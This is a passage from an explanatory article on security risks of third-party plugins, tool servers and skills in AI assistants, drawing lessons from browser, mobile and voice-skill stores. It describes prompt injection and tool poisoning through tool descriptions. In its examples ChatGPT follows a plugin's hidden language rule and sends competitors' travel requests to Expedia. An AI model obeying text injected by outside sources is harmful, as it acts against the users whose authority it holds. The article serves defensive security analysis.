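# Third-party apps, plugins and tool servers as a security weakness in AI assistants

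## How extensions connect to a hardened assistant

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude consists of a language model and an application around it. The application, or host, holds the user's session, displays the conversation and carries out the actions specified in the model's output. A language model by itself only produces text, so it cannot look up today's flights or move a meeting. Assistants get such abilities from extensions, which are components that a user attaches. The developer of an extension is very often a company or individual with no tie to the assistant's maker.

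Companies that build AI assistants put considerable effort into hardening them, which means making them resist misuse and manipulation. They can train and test their own model and application before release, but they cannot do this for every combination of extensions that users will later attach, and each extension brings in third-party material. How much of the hardening still works once extensions are attached depends on what they are and how they connect.

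### Kinds of extension

Companies use the terms "app", "connector", "plugin" and "skill" in overlapping ways, and OpenAI has changed what it means by "plugin" since 2023. The underlying building blocks are the tool server and the skill.

A tool server is a program that offers functions an assistant can call, such as a flight search or a database query. Most assistants find and call tool servers through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic, the maker of Claude, introduced in November 2024. With a common protocol, three assistants and three services need six connections instead of nine separate integrations (Schlapbach, 2026, *The Convergence of Schema-Guided Dialogue Systems and the Model Context Protocol*). This also helps attackers, because one hostile server can now reach the users of many assistants.

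Where the server runs matters a great deal for security. A remote server runs on infrastructure the developer operates, and the assistant reaches it over the internet. OpenAI's *Build an MCP server* explains how to write this kind. A local server is an ordinary program on the user's own computer. The plugin documentation for Base, a blockchain network, rates remote servers as requiring less trust and classes local ones as arbitrary code execution, which means the power to run any program on the user's machine. Attackers usually have to break in to get that power, but a local server gets it through a normal installation.

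A skill is a folder of written instructions for a task, often with scripts, that an assistant loads. *From Skills and Tools to Portable Agent Plugins* (Kirschner, 2026) gives the example of a deployment assistant, where a skill would explain how a particular organization handles deployment. The host copies the instructions into the model's context, the text the model uses to produce a reply, rather than executing them. Any scripts in the folder run wherever the assistant runs code, which for a coding assistant is often the user's own machine.

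A plugin is an installable package of these parts. In ChatGPT, it may hold skills, a tool server and an optional visual interface that appears alongside the conversation (OpenAI, *Plugins*). Kapner (2026) warns in *Securing Claude Code plug-ins*, an article for Red Hat's developer site, that installing a plugin in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, gives third-party code full access to the user's terminal, local files and environment variables. Environment variables are settings that the operating system passes to a program, and developers often keep passwords and keys in them. Anthropic calls a tool server in its own directory a "connector" and offers the same catalog in its web, desktop, mobile and coding products.

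### One tool call

Suppose a user has attached a travel company's tool server and asks for a flight to Lisbon on Friday.

Before the model can use the server, the host opens a connection, exchanges protocol versions and lists of supported features with the server, and requests its list of tools. For each tool, the server returns a name, a description in ordinary language, and a schema that formally lists the inputs the tool accepts. The host places all this in the model's context.

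The model then processes the user's request together with the tool descriptions and selects a tool. In ordinary software, a programmer decides in advance which function handles which request. Here, the choice depends on how the descriptions are worded, and the wording also affects how the model fills in the tool's inputs. For example, the travel site Kayak had a ChatGPT plugin in 2023 whose departure field came with a note that the origin would be approximated if the user did not specify one. The note is helpful and harmless, but it shows how text written by a third party becomes part of the assistant's instructions.

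The model cannot run anything itself, so it outputs a structured request with the tool's name and the inputs. The host checks whether the action needs the user's approval. If the service requires a sign-in, the host attaches an access token, a credential that lets a program act on the user's account without the password. The host then sends the call to the travel company with the user's authority.

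The server then runs its code and returns a result. The host adds the result to the model's context, and the model either writes an answer or requests another call. By this point the context contains the user's question, the tool descriptions and the server's reply, all as text.

Companies harden an assistant through four main measures. They train the model to refuse harmful requests and to give little weight to instructions in outside text. They have the host ask for the user's approval before it takes an action with consequences. They run code in a sandbox, which limits it to certain files and network addresses. They also monitor conversations for attacks as they happen, using filters and logs.

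| Step | Hardening that still applies | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|
| The user installs the extension and a local server starts | The install prompt; a sandbox, if the host provides one | The model's training plays no part, because the code runs before the model has processed anything |
| The host loads the tool descriptions | Training against manipulation; monitoring | The user approved the extension, usually without seeing this text |
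| The model selects a tool and fills in the inputs | Training; monitoring | The model has only the developer's word for what the tool does |
| The host runs the call | Approval prompts; a sandbox around local code | The host cannot observe what a remote server does with the data |
| The result returns | Training; monitoring | The approval came before the result existed |

Approval prompts are the security measure users know best, and they rely partly on information from the extension's developer. OpenAI requires developers to label each tool so that ChatGPT can distinguish tools that only retrieve data from those that send, change or delete something, and can ask for confirmation before using the latter. OpenAI reviews these labels when a plugin is submitted, and says wrong or missing labels are a common reason for rejection. This review is a real check, but it happens at submission, and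 a remote server keeps running on the developer's machines long afterwards.

Sandboxing is similarly partial. Under the rules in OpenAI's *Security & Privacy*, a plugin's visual interface runs in an isolated frame that cannot use privileged browser functions and can fetch data only from declared addresses. OpenAI places no network restrictions on the server behind the interface, which receives the user's data, so any limits come from the developer's hosting environment.

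An extension brings in code, which a local server or a skill's script can run on the user's machine. It also brings in text, both when it connects and with every result it returns. It gets access to accounts through tokens the user grants. The developer can change a remote server at any time, while its name in the user's list stays the same. Each of these needs a different defense. A malicious local program can do damage even if the model resists all manipulation, and a remote service can misuse a mailbox it has permission to read even if the laptop has a flawless sandbox.

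### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

Prompt injection is text from an outside source that the model treats as an instruction although the user did not give it. This can happen because a language model receives the user's words, the host's rules and the extension's text through the same channel. The host can mark where each part comes from, and the company can train the model to respect the marks. Training makes mistakes less frequent but does not rule them out, because the model still has to work out from the text what it should act on.

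A harmless case from 2023 shows the effect. Umar Iqbal, Tadayoshi Kohno and Franziska Roesner tested AMZPRO, a ChatGPT plugin that helped sellers write product descriptions for Amazon. Its description for the model contained an instruction to reply always in English. ChatGPT normally answers in the language of the question. With AMZPRO enabled it answered a question in Urdu in English, and it went on using English for the rest of the session although the plugin itself was never called into use. The developer probably just wanted English product listings. (Researchers call prompt injection in a tool's description or other metadata tool poisoning, whether or not the effect is as mild as this.)

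The case also illustrates an older idea from computer security, the confused deputy, which is a program led to use its legitimate authority on behalf of someone who lacks that authority. AMZPRO could not itself control how ChatGPT talked with a user about other matters, but ChatGPT could, and it followed the plugin's text. An assistant with access tokens for a mailbox, a calendar and a company's files could give away much more. An attacker who can get text in front of it does not need to steal the tokens, because the assistant already holds them and the services accept its requests as the user's own. Checking who sent a request therefore does not help much, because the check does not show whether the user or the attacker wanted it made.

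### The first plugins and the first threat model

OpenAI added plugins to ChatGPT in March 2023. These were much simpler than today's packages, each consisting of a short manifest, with separate descriptions for the user and the model, and a specification of the web service behind it, which the developer hosted. No plugin code ran on the user's computer. Even so, Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner (2023) found enough security weaknesses to build a taxonomy of them in *LLM Platform Security*, and it is still a useful guide to the subject.

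They used threat modeling, the systematic search for ways a system could come to harm. They listed what users, plugins and the platform could each do, assumed that none of them could trust the others, and asked how each might attack the others. They then read the manifests and specifications of the 268 plugins in OpenAI's store on June 6, 2023, and installed and tried the ones that looked risky. They revised the taxonomy when they found a new possibility in a plugin or learned that a suspected attack was infeasible.

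The framework covers these risks between plugins and users: takeover of a machine or account, excessive data collection, manipulation, and refusal of service in either direction. Two plugins for managing servers needed credentials for those servers, and one asked users to type a password or private key into the chat. Another plugin turned conversations into PDF files, so it received any credentials they contained, although its privacy policy stated that it collected no personal information.

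A plugin can attack the platform by taking over the session, as AMZPRO did to a small extent. The taxonomy also includes attacks by the platform on a plugin. The platform could divert requests meant for the plugin to its own service, or record the plugin's data. The researchers also put an accident in this category. ChatGPT returned the same shoe recommendations for two shopping plugins, although one of the shops sold beauty products, and had very likely made up the second set.

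Plugins can also interfere with each other. The description of Expedia's plugin instructed ChatGPT to use it for every travel question, and when the researchers installed two competitors alongside it, ChatGPT sent their travel requests to Expedia without asking which service they preferred. In another test, they asked to shop through Tira, and ChatGPT chose a different company's plugin that covered the same store. Neither case required an intrusion, because the plugins influenced ChatGPT's choice only through their descriptions.

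Iqbal and colleagues counted 35 plugins that could harvest user data, 27 that could hijack a user's account on another service, and six that could hijack the platform. The researchers stress that these capabilities may come from bugs, poor practice or the platform's design rather than malice. They carried out no attacks, so the figures don't measure how often plugins cause harm.

When the researchers reported their findings to OpenAI before publication, OpenAI thanked them and replied that the issues posed no security risk to the platform. The researchers answered that users and plugins were at risk as well. Part of the disagreement seems to be about whose security counts, and on that the researchers have the better case, because a user whose password has gone to a stranger is harmed even if the platform is intact. At least one plugin's developer told the researchers that it had also reported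 its problem to OpenAI, which was the only one able to fix it and had not done so.

The paper proposes three defenses borrowed from browsers and phones. The platform could host the plugins' code, which would let it review every update. It could introduce permissions, as mobile systems do. It could also run each plugin in its own sandbox with a defined way to exchange data. ChatGPT at the time put all plugins into one shared conversation. OpenAI's isolated frame now provides similar separation for the visual interface, but the proposals still seem relevant to the server's code and the text in the model's context.

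### From plugins to an app platform

OpenAI later turned the 2023 plugins into "actions", which users accessed through customized versions of ChatGPT. MCP, released in November 2024, allowed extensions to spread more widely by giving developers one way to connect to many assistants. It also made local tool servers common. These run code on the user's machine, which creates a risk that the first plugins did not pose.

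In October 2025 OpenAI previewed apps inside ChatGPT. *OpenAI launches apps inside ChatGPT, with new Apps SDK*, a DeepLearning.AI newsletter item, lists Booking.com, Canva, Coursera, Expedia, Figma, Spotify and Zillow as the first partners. It also mentions a plan to open submissions and a browsable directory within the year. The directory opened in December. *Найновіші функції OpenAI спрямовані на модель магазину додатків* (Сизов, 2026), a digest of TechCrunch reporting, treats that launch as an earlier experiment with the app-store model that OpenAI has since taken further.

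Developers who wanted to offer the same skill and tool server in several assistants had to maintain a separate manifest for each, according to GitHub's *Agent Plugins 1.0 in VS Code, Copilot CLI, and the Copilot app* (2026). On August 6, 2026, Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI, Vercel and Anysphere, the maker of the code editor Cursor, published Agent Plugins 1.0, a common package format meant to end this duplication. Google joined them as a maintainer the same day. Vercel's *Introducing Agent Plugins 1.0.0* lists ChatGPT and Codex, Cursor, GitHub Copilot, Kiro and VS Code as the hosts that supported it at launch. Anthropic is not among the maintainers or on that list, although its products support skills and MCP servers, the two components in the package format.

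In the Agent Plugins specification, a plugin is a directory with a manifest, an optional folder of skills and an optional file that lists tool servers. Each server is either a command to start on the user's machine or a web address. The manifest must give the format version and a name, but the author is optional. Hosts must reject any file path in the package that leads outside the plugin's directory. This protects against path traversal, but the specification states that the rule does not sandbox the program once it runs. Each host decides whether a local server inherits the user's environment variables, how to handle sign-in and how to store credentials.

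In Google's announcement, *Agent Plugins package your skills, tools, and more*, Hou, Wang and Blount (2026) acknowledge that version 1 has no permission model, no sandboxing requirement and no way to verify where a plugin came from. They defend this as the right choice because a code editor, a command-line tool and a managed company platform have different obligations to their users. The argument is reasonable as engineering, and a single permission scheme might well have delayed the standard for years. But it means that plugins can move between hosts without keeping the same protections. The same plugin may run inside a sandbox with a stripped environment in one host and with the user's full privileges in another, and the user can't tell which from the package.

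OpenAI made its largest move in this area on September 29, 2026, at its developer conference. CNA's *ChatGPT maker wants to be the App Store for AI* (2026) describes the aim as turning ChatGPT into an app store where companies, including Adobe, can offer their software. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) puts the potential audience at 1.2 billion people a week. Shipper's *Vibe Check* (2026), reported from the launch, describes the new "plugin extensions" (OpenAI's product name, narrower than "extension" in the general sense) as full apps within ChatGPT, with a directory and automatic recommendations in conversations. Anthropic similarly makes every connector in its directory eligible for suggestion in a chat when it seems relevant. Users who once had to look for an extension may now be offered one during a task by an assistant they already trust.

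Users still choose their plugins and approve each one's access, according to the Chinese technology reporter 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI ChatGPT 插件扩展升级*. But OpenAI is also adding support for a proposed addition to MCP that lets an event in a connected app start an automated task. In the launch example, a new item on a project board prompts ChatGPT to read the linked documents and draft a plan while the user is away. Other people may well have written both the item and the documents. An approval prompt offers protection here only if the task stops and waits for the user to return.

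## What browser extensions, mobile apps and voice skills showed

Web browsers, smartphones and smart speakers opened up to outside developers before AI assistants did. Browser extensions, also called add-ons, are the closest comparison because they work inside sessions where the user has already signed in, much as an assistant's extensions do.

### A browser design for honest developers

Browser add-ons do jobs such as blocking advertisements, filling in passwords and checking grammar. In 2010, Firefox add-ons ran with the user's full privileges, so they could read and write any file and start other programs. A website that exploited a bug in an add-on could do the same. *Protecting Browsers from Extension Vulnerabilities* (Barth et al., 2010) examined 25 popular Firefox add-ons and found that 88% needed less than the full set of privileges. Reducing those privileges would have been difficult,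 though, because 76% used programming interfaces that were more powerful than they needed.

The three researchers proposed a new design, based on least privilege, privilege separation and isolation, that Google adopted for Chrome. Under least privilege, an add-on can use only the powers its developer has listed in a file inside the package, such as reading bookmarks or contacting a particular website. Privilege separation splits the add-on into a content script, which reads and changes web pages, and a core, which holds the permissions and exchanges messages with the content script but does not touch web pages directly. Isolation gives the content script its own variables and functions, so a hostile page cannot tamper with them.

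In a grammar checker, for example, the content script reads what the user types and passes the text to the core, which sends it to the developer's server. If a hostile page exploits a bug in the content script, the attacker controls a component with very little power. To get further, the attacker has to exploit the core through the message channel.

This design protects users from well-meant but buggy add-ons. It does much less against a malicious developer, because a grammar checker may legitimately need permission to read every page, and a malicious add-on with the same permission can steal what it reads. In *An Evaluation of the Google Chrome Extension Security Architecture*, Carlini, Felt and Wagner (2012) tested the design only against outside attackers. They wrote that malicious add-ons require completely different measures, such as warnings, scans of the store and user ratings.

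A manual review of 100 Chrome add-ons, the 50 most popular and 50 chosen at random, found 70 vulnerabilities in 40 of them. The reviewers built working attacks to confirm their findings. The popular add-ons were no safer, as 22 of them had flaws, compared with 18 of the random ones.

Isolation worked very well. Only three add-ons had a vulnerable content script, although developers had made many mistakes that would have been more dangerous without isolation. Permissions would usually have limited the damage if an attacker had taken over an add-on's core. This was possible in 27 add-ons, but fewer than half of them had access to every website.

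Privilege separation mattered less, because most attacks on the core could avoid the content script. Of the 50 flaws in cores, 44 came from scripts or data that the add-on fetched over an unencrypted connection, where an attacker on the same public Wi-Fi network could alter them. The researchers also asked what would happen if an attacker compromised content scripts that had no known flaws. In 38% of the add-ons they checked for this, the developer had built a message channel that would let the content script use some or all of the core's powers, a confused deputy problem within a single program.

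In 31 of the 100 add-ons, at least one flaw existed because the developer had ignored one of two very simple security rules, for example by not using an encrypted connection where one was available. Carlini and colleagues reached 32 of the developers. Nineteen fixed their flaws, and seven acknowledged them but had not finished fixing them by February 2012. Two of the add-ons still unpatched were Google's own. Some developers had meanwhile introduced new flaws.

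The researchers therefore argued for compulsory rules. A ban on unencrypted scripts and on scripts embedded in the text of a page would have prevented 47 of the 50 flaws in cores. The ban on embedded scripts would also have broken 79 of the 100 add-ons, but the researchers judged that developers could adapt all of them without major changes. From Chrome 18, Google imposed a mandatory policy of this kind on add-ons that used new features, partly because of the study. This is probably the most encouraging result in the history of add-ons, because Google made a large class of mistakes impossible while keeping the work manageable for developers. Agent Plugins 1.0, by contrast, leaves sandboxing and permissions to each host.

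### Hostile developers and the limits of review

Google's main defense against malicious developers is to review what they submit. *Trends and Lessons from Three Years Fighting Malicious Extensions* (Jagpal, Dingle and colleagues, 2015) is the company's own account of the early years. Over three years, Google detected 9,523 malicious add-ons, nearly 10% of everything submitted to the Chrome Web Store. It removed half of them within 25 minutes of their creation, and fewer than 100 escaped immediate detection. The paper puts the system's detection rate at 96.5%. Screening made the store much safer, but the true rate may be lower because no store can count the malicious add-ons that nobody finds.

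Independent researchers later found much longer delays. In *What is in the Chrome Web Store?*, Hsu, Tran and Fass (2024) used a daily archive of the store to examine add-ons that Google had removed for malware or policy violations between July 2020 and May 2023, plus a set with known vulnerabilities. Those with malware had stayed in the store for an average of 380 days after their last update. One, TeleApp, lasted eight and a half years. Half of the add-ons with vulnerabilities discovered in 2021 were still listed and still vulnerable two years later.

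These results may be consistent with Google's. A few very long stays could raise the average to 380 days even if many add-ons were removed quickly, and the two studies cover different periods. Hsu and colleagues call their figure a lower bound, since an add-on may have been harmful before its last update. The figure could also be too high for add-ons that became harmful through a change on their developer's server. Either way, harmful add-ons that aren't caught quickly seem to stay available long enough to do serious damage.

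The number of people affected is less certain. The user counts of all the removed and vulnerable add-ons total 346 million, including 280 million for malware, but someone with three such add-ons is counted three times. Users' ratings were little help in spotting malware, since the median score among malware add-ons with ratings was almost exactly five stars, the same as for harmless ones.

Google's review also made little use of past decisions. Hsu and colleagues describe nine screenshot add-ons with the same background code. Google removed three of them for policy violations, in January, February and March 2023, although none had been updated in between. Moreno, Vallina-Rodriguez and Tapiador (2024) investigated this more systematically in *Did I Vet You Before?*. They collected 366,617 add-ons over four years, along with the labels Google attaches to those it removes, and built a tool that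 compares how add-ons behave.

The tool flagged 17,021 add-ons still in the store that closely resembled ones Google had already removed. The researchers found that 86% of infringing add-ons were identical or extremely similar to earlier removals. Most were probably more of a nuisance than a danger, since 83% of those in the largest groups simply replaced the new-tab page. The number is therefore a better measure of how consistently Google enforced its rules than of how many users were harmed.

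Outside scanners offered little additional protection. Moreno and colleagues took 5,647 add-ons that Google had labeled as malware and looked them up in VirusTotal, a service that collects the verdicts of many antivirus engines. VirusTotal had no record of 95% of them, and no engine flagged another 3%. A company that relied on ordinary antivirus software to check its employees' add-ons would have missed nearly all of this malware.

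An add-on removed from one store can also remain available in another. Chrome and Microsoft's Edge can run almost the same add-ons, but Google and Microsoft review them separately. In *Two Heads are Better Than One*, Chaudhry, Dalla Valle and Fass (2026) found 11 malicious add-ons, with almost 134,000 users between them, that remained available for Edge after Google had removed the Chrome versions as malware. They had stayed there for an average of 551 days, and some received updates during that time. In December 2025 the researchers reported seven that were still malicious and available. Microsoft confirmed five and took them down within a day.

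The quick response suggests that Microsoft had mainly lacked the information. Google publishes reasons for some removals, but it gave none for 72% of the removed Chrome add-ons in the study. Microsoft and Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, publish no reasons. The same problem could easily arise with AI assistants, because a common protocol lets the same tool server appear in many directories.

### Trusted add-ons that turned hostile

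An add-on can also become dangerous after users have come to trust it. Chrome and Edge install updates automatically. This normally improves security because users get fixes without doing anything, but it also lets a malicious update reach them.

On December 24, 2024, an attacker gained access to the Chrome Web Store account of Cyberhaven, a data-security company. An employee had followed a link in a fraudulent email and authorized a third-party app, giving it permission to publish on the company's behalf. According to the company's preliminary analysis (Cyberhaven, 2024), the employee had multi-factor authentication and Google's strongest account protection switched on. Neither prevented the attack, because the employee granted the access through Google's genuine authorization page and the attacker never needed the password.

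The attacker uploaded an altered copy of Cyberhaven's add-on, and Google approved it after the store's usual security review. Ting (2024), the company's chief executive, writes in *Cyberhaven's Chrome extension security incident and what we're doing about it* that the hostile code was active for about 25 hours. Cyberhaven's security team discovered it late on Christmas Day and removed the package within an hour. The code could take cookies and signed-in sessions for certain websites, and on the machines that Cyberhaven analyzed, it targeted Facebook advertising accounts.

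The number of people who received the update is unclear. An alert from RH-ISAC, an industry group that shares threat information, puts it at about 400,000 (*Cyberhaven Extension Compromise Part of Broader Campaign Affecting Multiple Chrome Extensions*). Cyberhaven says the update reached only the customers whose browsers updated during those 25 hours, so the higher figure may be the add-on's whole user base. Cyberhaven's *Final analysis* (2025) cites an investigation of the wider campaign by the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton, which identified more than 30 other add-ons as potentially compromised, with over 2.6 million users in total.

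Cyberhaven then stopped employees from authorizing outside apps without a security review, and removed several senior developers' standing access to Google's store. It also planned to host the add-on itself and have separate software on customers' computers verify it, because the store gave it little control over publication and no way to sign the package. It planned to give customers more say over when updates arrived. Smaller developers, who write many of the add-ons that people use, could hardly afford all these measures.

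In other cases the publisher seems to have been the attacker. The Hacker News (2025) reported on a group that Koi Security, which sells protection against such add-ons, calls ShadyPanda. Koi traced the group's activity over seven years. Five add-ons with 300,000 installations received a malicious update in mid-2024, and three of these had operated legitimately for years. Google had at one point featured and verified one of the five, Clean Master. After the update, the add-ons fetched new code from a server every hour and ran it with full access to the browser.

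Five more add-ons from the same publisher, with about four million installations, recorded users' search queries and the web addresses they visited. Koi puts the campaign's total at 4.3 million installations, but the attackers may have inflated the counts to make the add-ons look popular. Microsoft later told Tom's Guide (*Over 4 million users hit with spyware*) that it had removed all the add-ons identified as malicious from its Edge store.

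Add-ons need further checks after submission, and those checks must be able to recognize a small harmful change in a familiar program. Koi blames marketplaces for reviewing add-ons at submission but not monitoring them afterwards, a gap its own product fills. That explanation fits the Cyberhaven case poorly, because Google reviewed the hostile update and approved it.

Some browser add-ons have already taken data from AI assistants. In July 2025, an update to Urban VPN Proxy, a free privacy tool with six million Chrome users, began collecting conversations from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other assistants. Koi, the security vendor that discovered this, found the same function in seven related add-ons and counted more than eight million users across Chrome and Edge. These figures are Koi's own. All but one of the add-ons carried a "Featured" badge, which in Google's store requires a review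 by Google staff. Collection continued even when the VPN was disconnected, and users could stop it only by uninstalling the add-on.

The publisher had disclosed some of this. It mentioned on its consent screen that it processed AI conversations, presenting this as a protective feature, and stated in its privacy policy that it disclosed AI prompts for marketing analytics. People who had installed the add-on before July 2025 had agreed to a different product and never saw the new consent screen. Hardening the assistant would not have helped, because the add-on read the conversation from the page in the user's browser.

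Google has made two changes that address these problems. Manifest V3, a set of technical rules released in November 2020, requires an add-on to carry all its resources inside the package instead of downloading them later, which gives reviewers a better chance of seeing what will run. The transition was slow, and almost 62% of Chrome add-ons still used the previous version in July 2023. Removing an add-on from the store does not uninstall it from users' computers. Since Chrome 117, the browser has also used Google's removal labels to disable known malware on those computers and warn users about other removed add-ons.

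The ban on downloaded code does not stop an add-on from downloading data that changes what its packaged code does. The hostile version of Cyberhaven's add-on, for example, received a list of target websites from the attacker's server. Data has even more influence on an AI assistant, because prompt injection can make the assistant treat data as instructions.

### Mobile apps: permissions and official stores

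Phones restricted outside software more from the start. Android and iOS run each app in its own sandbox and require permission for access to sensitive resources such as contacts or location. Just before installation, early versions of Android listed all the permissions an app requested, and the user had to accept them all or not install the app.

Felt, Ha, Egelman and colleagues (2012), in *Android Permissions*, studied whether Android's permission screen helped users. They ran an online survey and laboratory interviews in which they watched people install apps. Most participants paid no attention to the screen, and few could explain correctly what the permissions allowed. A notable minority looked at the screen and understood it reasonably well. Even a few such users may help others by warning them in reviews, but the screen itself gave most people little protection.

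Google later changed Android so that apps ask for sensitive permissions when they first need them. A request for the camera makes more sense after the user taps a button to take a photo, and the user can refuse it and keep the app. Users can judge whether an app needs their location now, but however the prompt is worded, they cannot see what the developer will do with the data afterwards. Approval prompts in AI assistants have the same weakness.

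Apple put more weight on reviewing apps before release. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2013) showed in *Jekyll on iOS* that an app could pass this review and later behave in ways the reviewers had not seen. Their experiment did not show how common such apps were, but it undermines the idea that reviewers can permanently certify an app by testing it once.

Official stores are nevertheless safer than the alternatives. *How Did That Get In My Phone?* (Kotzias, Caballero and Bilge, 2021) used data from a security company's customers to trace how unwanted apps reached Android devices. Most unwanted installations came from Google Play because most installations of any kind did. A considerably larger share of installations from other stores were unwanted. Accurate headlines about malware in an official store can therefore put users at greater risk if they lead people to install apps from elsewhere.

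Google also publishes yearly totals of the apps it has blocked and the developer accounts it has banned. These totals show that Google does a lot of screening, but they exclude apps that got through undetected, and a rise can mean either better detection or more attacks.

### Voice skills and code the store never held

Voice assistant skills are the closest precedent for remote tool servers. (They are different from the folders of instructions, also called skills, that AI assistants load.) To register a skill for Amazon's Alexa, a developer submits the phrases that start it and a description of what it does. When a user speaks to the skill, Amazon turns the speech into a structured request and sends it to the developer's code, which returns the reply text. Amazon certifies the skill before listing it, but the code can run on a server the developer controls.

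In *Dangerous Skills Got Certified*, Cheng, Wilson and colleagues (2020) tested this certification by submitting skills that deliberately broke the platforms' content and privacy rules, including the rules for children's products. Amazon eventually certified all of them. Google's review of voice apps for its assistant was stricter but still passed a substantial share. The violations were fairly plain, and a careful tester who tried the skills thoroughly should have caught many of them. The results are therefore evidence against how well the reviews were carried out, as well as against the principle behind them.

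*Hey Alexa, is this Skill Safe?* (Lentzsch, Shah and colleagues, 2021), a study of about 90,000 Alexa skills, found that developers could change a skill's server code after certification without a new review by Amazon. A skill could pass with harmless questions and later start asking for personal information, which more careful testing at certification could not have prevented. Developers could also publish under the name of a well-known company, so the listing was a poor guide to who had made the skill. Many skills with access to sensitive data had privacy policies that did not fully disclose how they used it.

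The study did not find that criminals were exploiting these weaknesses on a large scale. The researchers looked for skills that imitated the spoken names of others and found no substantial abuse. Voice skills may have been a poor target, as most did very little and few held valuable data. AI assistants connected to mailboxes and company files offer far more to steal, so the lack of substantial abuse in voice skills is weak evidence that remote tool servers will remain safe.

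Every new version of a browser add-on passes through the store as a package, so researchers can go back years later and establish when the code changed. Koi used this method to date the change in Urban VPN to July 2025. When the developer of a voice skill changes code on a private server, the platform receives no package and outsiders have nothing to archive. They can only keep testing the skill and compare its answers.

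### What carries over to AI assistants

Much of this experience applies directly to assistants, because their makers deal with the same kinds of developers, stores and updates. The comparison is limited, though, because browser protections depend on a reasonably clear line between code, which runs, and text, which the program displays or processes, and assistants have no such line.

The other difference is that in an AI assistant, several extensions may share one context. Chrome keeps a hostile page away from an add-on's core, and Alexa passes a conversation to one skill at a time. AI assistants often lack this separation, so Expedia's ChatGPT plugin could draw travel requests away from its competitors.

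| Lesson from earlier platforms | Does it carry over? | What is different in an assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions limit the damage from a flaw | Partly | They can restrict a local program or an access token, but hostile text can still influence how the model uses other permissions |
| Separating the component that reads hostile content from the one with power protects users | Only with a new design | The same model usually reads outside text and decides which tools to call |
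| Compulsory rules work better than advice | Yes for code and connections | No rule can reliably separate harmful instructions from ordinary text |
| Approval at submission does not cover later changes | Yes, especially for remote servers | A server can change without a new package for anyone to review |
| Comparing new submissions with removed ones catches copies | Yes for packages | Server code is out of sight, and a rewritten description can have the same effect |
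| Most users do not study permission requests | Probably | The model may choose the action, so the user has to judge a step that they did not plan |
| Removal must also disable installed copies | Yes | Several hosts may connect to the same server, and each has to block it |

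## Review before listing, and the malicious skills that passed it

A company that runs a directory of extensions can examine each one before listing it. Its reviewers can read everything in a skill's folder, but they can see a remote tool server only from the outside. Amazon had the same limited view when it certified Alexa skills.

### What a reviewer can see

If the travel company from the Lisbon example wanted to submit its tool server to ChatGPT's directory, OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* would require it to verify its identity first. This gives OpenAI someone to hold responsible and makes it harder for a banned developer to return under another name. Verification would not help against a stolen developer account, which is how an attacker reached Cyberhaven's customers.

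The reviewer can then read the listing and all the text the server supplies to the model, including tool names, descriptions and input fields, and a careful reviewer can catch a lot. OpenAI bans descriptions that steer the model toward one plugin over another, which would rule out the wording that brought Expedia's plugin every travel request in 2023. It also bans text, encoded or not, that seeks secrets, overrides the platform's safeguards or conceals what a tool does. Plugins may no longer ask for passwords, as one did in 2023.

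Each tool also carries three labels, which state whether it only reads data, whether it can do something destructive or irreversible, and whether it reaches public or open-ended destinations such as the web. If a tool that cancels bookings is labeled read-only, a reviewer can tell that the label is wrong without access to the server. OpenAI no longer asks developers to justify their labels. An automated review flags doubtful ones, and the developer can appeal.

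The privacy policy must cover what data the company collects, why, who receives it and how long the company keeps it. A reviewer can check that the policy is complete, but not that the company follows it.

The demo account is probably the most useful part of the submission. The developer has to provide a working login with sample data, so a reviewer can call every tool and compare the results with the descriptions. If the flight search changed a booking, the change might show up in the account. But if the server sent each passenger's name and itinerary to a data broker, the reviewer would see the same reply. A dishonest developer knows which login belongs to the reviewer and can turn off the malicious behavior for that login alone.

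The program that runs these tools stays on the travel company's machines. OpenAI bans general-purpose tools that fetch further operations later, because no reviewer would have seen those operations. The ban keeps the list of tools complete, but the company can still change what each tool does.

Skills and local tool servers are easier to inspect because their files come in a package. A reviewer with enough time can read every line of the instructions and scripts. But the package may point to things outside it, such as a program to download or a web page with further instructions, and approving the package does not establish that those are safe.

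### How the directories differ

Anthropic has two levels of review for connectors. When a developer submits one, Anthropic automatically scans it for compliance with its policies and by default lists it with a "Community" label. Anthropic may later select connectors that seem highly useful for a slower review, in which people test whether every tool works. Those that pass get a "Verified" label, which developers cannot apply for.

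Anthropic says that verification "isn't a security audit" and that the developer controls the tools and can change them afterwards. Claude shows a reminder before a user connects a Community connector, but once connected, its tools have the same capabilities and user-granted access as any other connector's. The label therefore helps users choose a connector but does little to limit the harm from a bad choice. Users can also connect a server by entering its address, without any review.

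It is reasonable for reviewers to give popular connectors the closest attention, since a flaw in one of them affects the most people. But a connector that a dozen companies use for payroll could do more damage than a recipe finder with a million users.

The official MCP registry, which opened in preview in 2025, is more permissive. It records where each server can be found and checks that the publisher controls the GitHub account or web domain in the server's name, which makes it hard to pose as a known company. It does not examine the server's code, and leaves scanning to the sites that host the packages and the directories that reuse its entries.

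DeepSeek, the Chinese AI company, had even fewer controls when it released Harness, a coding agent, as a developer preview in August 2026. Models, tools, storage and the interface are plugins in Harness, and users can swap any of them. The "community plugins" link on DeepSeek's website leads to a tag on GitHub, the code-hosting site, and anyone can put that tag on any project.

*我们拆了 1.1 万个 DeepSeek Harness 插件，发现官方几乎没有建立插件治理机制*, published by the Chinese technology site Leiphone, found about 11,000 projects tagged as Harness plugins on August 25, but no official directory, code signing, list of recommended plugins or channel for security reports. The fourth-ranked project was a résumé builder from 2020 whose owner had added the tag. Someone had reviewed the projects one by one and published 1,883 rejections, 93% of them because Harness could not install the project as a plugin. The most downloaded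 plugin was an unofficial store, with about 159,000 downloads a week, so users evidently wanted a proper one.

DeepSeek's *Safe Use Policy* advises people to install only extensions that are from trusted sources and "have been reviewed". It doesn't specify who should review them, so in practice users must do it themselves. The policy also gives an address for reporting vulnerabilities.

DeepSeek plans to open an official plugin marketplace. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek plans official plugin marketplace as Harness daily users reach 1.54 million* (2026), there were about 35,000 third-party plugins by early November, and roughly 60% of active users had made or installed at least one. Given what Leiphone found, many of these plugins may not work. DeepSeek also promised to make its plugin interface more secure, but TechNode mentions no rules for reviewing plugins before they are listed. If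 DeepSeek sets those rules only after the marketplace opens, it will have tens of thousands of existing plugins to review at once.

### The first campaigns on ClawHub

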